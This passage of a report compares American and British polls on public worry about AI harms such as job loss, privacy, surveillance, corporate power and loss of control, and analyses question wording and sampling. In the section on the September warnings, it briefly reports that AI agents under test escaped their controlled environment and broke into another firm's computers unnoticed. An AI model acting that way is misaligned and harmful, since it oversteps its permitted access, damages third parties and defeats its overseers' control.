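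Of 20 possible harms from AI, job loss worried the most Americans (64%), followed by people losing the ability to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%), according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent…*. Criminal use and surveillance were also among the most common worries. AI "going rogue" came last, at 27%. Only the top three harms worried a majority, so the share worried about surveillance was between 27% and 50%, at most 23 points above the share worried about AI going rogue.

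Fewer than half of Americans were worried about surveillance, compared with Pew's 70% for misuse of personal information. The flagging step probably explains much of the difference. Anyone who didn't flag a harm counted as not worried about it, and people working through a list of 20 will skip some harms that they would have called worrying if asked directly.

The word "personally" may matter even more. People can believe that rogue AI is a serious danger to the world without feeling personally concerned about it, whereas surveillance affects them as individuals. Pew's open-ended question was about risks to society, and more people named loss of control than privacy. The two surveys differ in other ways too, but this difference in wording could be a large part of why they rank the worries in opposite orders.

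The rogue AI item may also have covered a narrower scenario than loss of control. The Decoder describes it as "a rogue AI destroying civilization", and people could lose control of an AI system without that happening.

None of the harms Anthropic named amounts to corporate power, so the Public Record can't show how that worry ranks against the others. It did find that only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution in the survey. The federal government got 20% and independent experts got 43%. When YouGov asked where the government should act, privacy came first of eight areas at 56%, ahead of child safety at 52%.

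Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in how the public sees the technology, and it chose the 20 harms. Still, the main results are unfavorable to the company. Losing control of AI, which Anthropic often warns about, came last among the worries, and hardly anyone trusts companies like Anthropic. The list of harms is a better reason for caution than any suspicion that Anthropic skewed the numbers.

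### People with AI or AI on its own

When Quinnipiac asked adults which concerned them more, 52% chose AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

Most people were more concerned about humans than machines, but this doesn't show that they worried more about privacy or corporate power than about losing control of AI. The first option describes misuse, which includes terrorism that has nothing to do with surveillance or technology companies. Few people would describe surveillance pricing, a typical complaint about corporate power, as doing harm to humanity. Some respondents may have had government surveillance in mind when they chose the first option, but we can't tell how many from this question.

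A third of Americans, a substantial share, picked the second option, which is closer to what the other camp fears. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The poll shows that more people chose that worry, not that they felt it much more strongly. At least 25% of adults both chose harm by humans and were concerned about human survival, since 52% chose the first and 73% were concerned about the second.

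The 73% may include people who fear that AI threatens human survival because they expect someone to use it to make a weapon. Quinnipiac's survival question didn't separate them from people who fear AI acting on its own.

### After the September warnings

September 2026 should have been a good time to test whether news about rogue AI changes public opinion. OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents it was testing that summer escaped their controlled environment and broke into another firm's computers, and that neither company knew at first. A researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Major AI companies called for slower development, and 69% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed this news.

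Pollsters can show whether opinion has changed only by asking the same question in the same form more than once. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society in a poll that ended on September 20, compared with 36% when the same question was asked in August. Despite the headline, this 3-point rise is weak evidence of a change. The margin of error was 3 points, and if the August poll was about as precise, the margin on the difference is about 4 points (the square root of 3² + 3²).

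Answers to Quinnipiac's repeated question moved slightly the other way. In March 2026, before the warnings, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). At the end of September it was 53%, which Quinnipiac called little changed.

Some evidence supports the other side. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll for *The Economist* from September 18 to 21, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Extinction fears have also risen among liberals, but YouGov compared 2026 with 2023, so most of the rise could have happened long before September.

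The warnings probably moved general opinion of AI by a few points at most. They may have raised fear of losing control by more, but a question about society or daily life would barely show it, because someone who already disliked AI over jobs and then read about the escaped agents would give the same answer as before. Quinnipiac's 73% and AP-NORC's 8 in 10 both date from the last days of September and could serve as a baseline if the pollsters repeat those questions.

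## UK public attitude trackers

The British government has surveyed people about data and AI since 2021 through its tracker, Public Attitudes to Data and AI. The tracker covers privacy in far more detail than most American polls, and by 2023 it also covered loss of control. But it treats data and AI largely as separate subjects, so it is less useful for ranking concern about privacy against concern about loss of control than its size would suggest.

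### Who runs the tracker and who answers

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body, launched the tracker in December 2021. The government later renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The research company Savanta conducts the interviews. The fourth wave, in July and August 2024, appears to be the latest. DSIT (2026) reports on a separate series, the Public Engagement Survey, which began in November 2025.

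DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) reports that Savanta interviewed 4,947 adults online for the fourth wave, through the sample supplier Cint. Savanta set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region and socio-economic grade, and weighted the answers to match the population. The sample is in effect opt-in, and its size does not protect against bogus respondents.

An online survey misses people who hardly use the internet, so Savanta also telephones about 200 of them in each wave. In 2024, people qualified if they met at least three of five conditions, such as not usually using email, finding smartphones difficult or preferring to shop in person. About half of those interviewed by phone were 75 or older.

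### How the questions changed

AI was a side topic at first in CDEI's tracker survey. Only one of the six main sections in the first-wave report, *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey* (2022), was about AI, and most of the others dealt with data. By the third wave in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, CDEI had shifted the focus towards AI.

Some later changes to the survey make trends hard to read. In 2023, people scored AI's overall impact on society from 0 to 10. CDEI counted scores of 8–10 as positive, and 14% of people fell in that band. A year later the positive share was 43%, but the positive band in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI, Wave 4* had widened to 6–10. The negative band had also widened, from 0–3 to 0–4, and the negative share rose from 25% to 33%. Most of the apparent tripling in optimism probably came from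 the new bands.

### The data questions

The questions about data are more consistent. The table combines results from the fourth-wave report and CDEI's third-wave report, *Public attitudes to data and AI*. Dashes mark years for which neither report gives a figure.

| Online respondents | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure storage, hacking or theft is among the greatest risks of data use | – | – | 57% | 57% |
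| Organisations selling data for profit is among the greatest risks | – | – | 55% | 54% |
| Agree that they control who uses their data and how | 33% | 29% | 35% | 35% |
| Agree that organisations face consequences for misusing data | – | 41% | 45% | 40% |
| Trust the NHS to act in their best interest | 89% | 89% | 85% | 85% |
| Trust the government to act in their best interest | – | – | 31% | 38% |

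The first two rows come from a question that asked people to pick risks from a list. In 2024, 33% also picked surveillance and 32% picked a lack of choice over when their data is shared. Weak security worried older people most. In 2023, 69% of those aged 55 and over picked it, compared with 42% of those under 35.

DSIT suggests that news about data breaches may explain why so many people picked security as a top risk. That may be part of the reason, but the share who picked it didn't change between 2023 and 2024, even though the share who recalled a story about a breach or leak fell from 36% to 17% among people who remembered a recent news story about data.

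People interviewed by telephone appear much more concerned than those surveyed online, but most of the gap could come from the form of the question. Of the telephone respondents, who had little digital experience, 93% called the sale of data a risk and 92% said the same of hacking or theft. DSIT concludes that this group is more likely to see each item as a risk, "often to a very large extent". However, online respondents could pick only three risks, while telephone respondents must have been able to pick more, because the six telephone figures in the report add up to 523%.

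Social media companies were the least trusted organisations in 2024. Only 33% of online respondents and 6% of the telephone sample trusted them to act in people's best interest. Trust in them fell after the first wave and has been flat since. Big technology companies, which the tracker lists separately, were trusted somewhat more. In 2023, 41% of respondents trusted them to use data to benefit society, compared with 28% for social media companies. The government's figure was also 41% in 2023 and rose to 46% in 2024, while DSIT found no significant change for big technology companies.

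The tracker's closest measure of attitudes to corporate power is an experiment in its fourth wave. Savanta showed each online respondent six pairs of imaginary data-sharing schemes and asked which they preferred in each pair. The schemes varied in who shared the data, who received it, what it was for and what safeguard applied. The organisations sharing and receiving the data together accounted for over 70% of people's preferences, and the safeguard for only 15%. DSIT estimates that, when the data was anonymous, people would choose a scheme about 76% of the time if the recipient was the NHS and 29% of the time if it was a big technology company. A score of 50% is neutral.

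DSIT infers that comfort with sharing data depends less on whether the data is anonymous than on who uses it. The experiment can't really support this, because half the respondents saw only anonymous schemes and half saw only identifiable ones, so nobody chose between the two. It does show that people avoided big technology companies even when told that their data couldn't be traced back to them. If they believed this, fear of exposure can't be their whole objection, and they may also object to what the companies would gain. Because respondents couldn't refuse to share, the results show which data users they preferred but not whether they were happy with any of them.

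### The AI questions

In August 2023, CDEI asked 4,225 online respondents to choose up to three of the greatest risks from using AI in society. The report gives these overall figures:

| Greatest risks from AI | Chosen by |
|---|---|
| Job displacement | 45% |
| Loss of human creativity and problem-solving | 35% |
| Humans losing control of AI | 34% |
| Use of AI for cyber-crime and terrorism | 23% |
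| Decisions that humans can't understand or explain | 23% |
| Bias and unfair outcomes | 14% |

Mental health was also a worry for 16% of people under 35 and 10% of those aged 55 and over.

The 34% is a strong result for loss of control because people could choose only three risks. CDEI grouped it with cyber-crime and terrorism as "existential risks", although the other two are forms of misuse. It also thought the result probably reflected the publicity such risks had received in the months before the survey. The reports contain no second measurement, so it's impossible to tell whether the worry outlasted the publicity.

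The 2023 list did not include privacy. DSIT added the option "AI will collect and use personal data without consent" in 2024, which put privacy and loss of control in the same question. Its report gives no percentages for that list, so readers would have to look for the ranking in the data tables that DSIT published separately.

In 2023, 57% picked data security and 34% picked loss of control, but these figures can't show which worried people more because each option was compared only with others on its own list. Someone who chose hacking from the data list and loss of control from the AI list would have added one to both totals without indicating which worried them more. The data question also wasn't about AI, and the theft of patient records from a hospital is a data risk even if the hospital has never used AI.

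DSIT also asked people for the word that best described their feelings about AI. "Scary" was the most common answer in 2024, given by 444 of 3,225 people, up from 292 of 3,132 in 2022. Over the same period, mentions of "robot" fell from 228 to 103. People apparently became more frightened of AI and thought less about robots, but one-word answers don't show what frightened them.

In an analysis of posts on X in 2024, DSIT found that some posts from news organisations highlighted a possible "loss of control" or a threat to humanity. Posts from X users more broadly covered surveillance, misinformation and cyber-attacks. The analysis was qualitative, and people who post on X are not a representative sample of the public.

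### Other British surveys

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has more recent figures from a better sample. In June 2026 it surveyed 3,510 adults in Great Britain, chosen at random from people who had completed earlier official surveys. ONS (2026) reports that 77% thought AI could negatively affect their lives by using their personal data without consent. The only more common concern was difficulty spotting fake news (81%), and cybercrime came third (63%). About one in three thought AI could put their job at risk, according to Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*.

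People could select as many of these as they liked, so the 77% is closer to a measure of how many people shared a concern than of how many put it first. The question was also about people's own lives, which helps explain why jobs came so far behind privacy. Only 4% of people aged 70 and over thought their job was at risk, presumably because few people that age were working. ONS reported no results about loss of control.

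The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how data and AI affect society, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, survey the public about particular uses of AI. In their 2023 survey, *How do people feel about AI?*, 68% of respondents were concerned that targeted social media adverts would lead to personal data being shared, and 57% were concerned that smart speakers would. In the same survey, 64% were concerned that employers would rely too heavily on AI rather than professional judgement when recruiting. According to slides from the Ada Lovelace Institute, concern about AI deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits rose from 44% in that survey to 59% in the second wave.

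The figures on recruitment and welfare are about human judgement in decisions that affect people's lives. Campaigners could easily mistake them for evidence that the public fears losing control of AI, but a system that wrongly rejects a benefit claim may be doing exactly what officials set it up to do.

Ipsos surveyed 3,727 British adults in May and June 2025 using its probability panel, which gives tablets to members without internet access. *What the UK thinks about AI* reports that 59% saw AI as a risk to national security, an answer that could refer to hostile states, terrorists or AI acting on its own. When it came to barriers to using generative AI, 38% named a lack of trust and 32% named data security and privacy. And 56% were uncomfortable with employers using AI to monitor staff performance for evaluations.

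King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) found that 42% deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of concerns about privacy and security. This is good evidence that privacy concerns affect behaviour, but it can't show that people care less about loss of control. People can protect their medical history by keeping it out of a chatbot, whereas using chatbots less wouldn't stop a company from losing control of its AI.

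The closest British question on fear of catastrophe comes from YouGov, which found that 75% of 1,287 UK adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. YouGov has also asked Britons about AI companies, and Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five said they weren't fans of the AI giants. However, people can dislike a company without thinking it has too much power.

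### Britain and the United States

The British figure of 75% is close to the 73% of Americans who told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The questions are worded similarly enough to compare, and the results show no sign of a national difference. YouGov's 2023 American figure of 46% isn't comparable, because that question was about AI ending the human race.

Large majorities in both the UK and the US also worry about their data when pollsters raise the subject. The ONS figure of 77% is close to the 71% of Americans who told Pew that AI would make their personal information less secure. The 6-point gap is not meaningful because the ONS asked about consent and Pew asked about security.

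Job loss came first in both CDEI's British list and Anthropic's American one. Loss of control came third in CDEI's list, whereas AI going rogue came last of 20 harms in Anthropic's. This difference probably has little to do with nationality, because CDEI offered a shorter list and asked about risks to society. Loss of control also did better in the American surveys when the question was about society rather than personal concerns. The British results fit that pattern but can't confirm it, because CDEI's list left out privacy and the ONS results don't cover loss of control.

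Trust in government may respond to elections in both the UK and the United States. British trust rose 7 points between the 2023 and 2024 waves, and interviews for the 2024 wave began less than two weeks after a general election brought in a new government. In the United States, Republicans became more confident in the government's ability to regulate AI after their party won the presidency, while Democrats became less confident.

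In Britain, the share of people who told the ONS that AI has more risks than benefits rose from 25% in August 2024 to 38% in June 2026, while the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited stayed between 50% and 52%. Pew asked about feelings rather than risks and benefits, so it is unknown whether American answers to the ONS question would also have become more negative.
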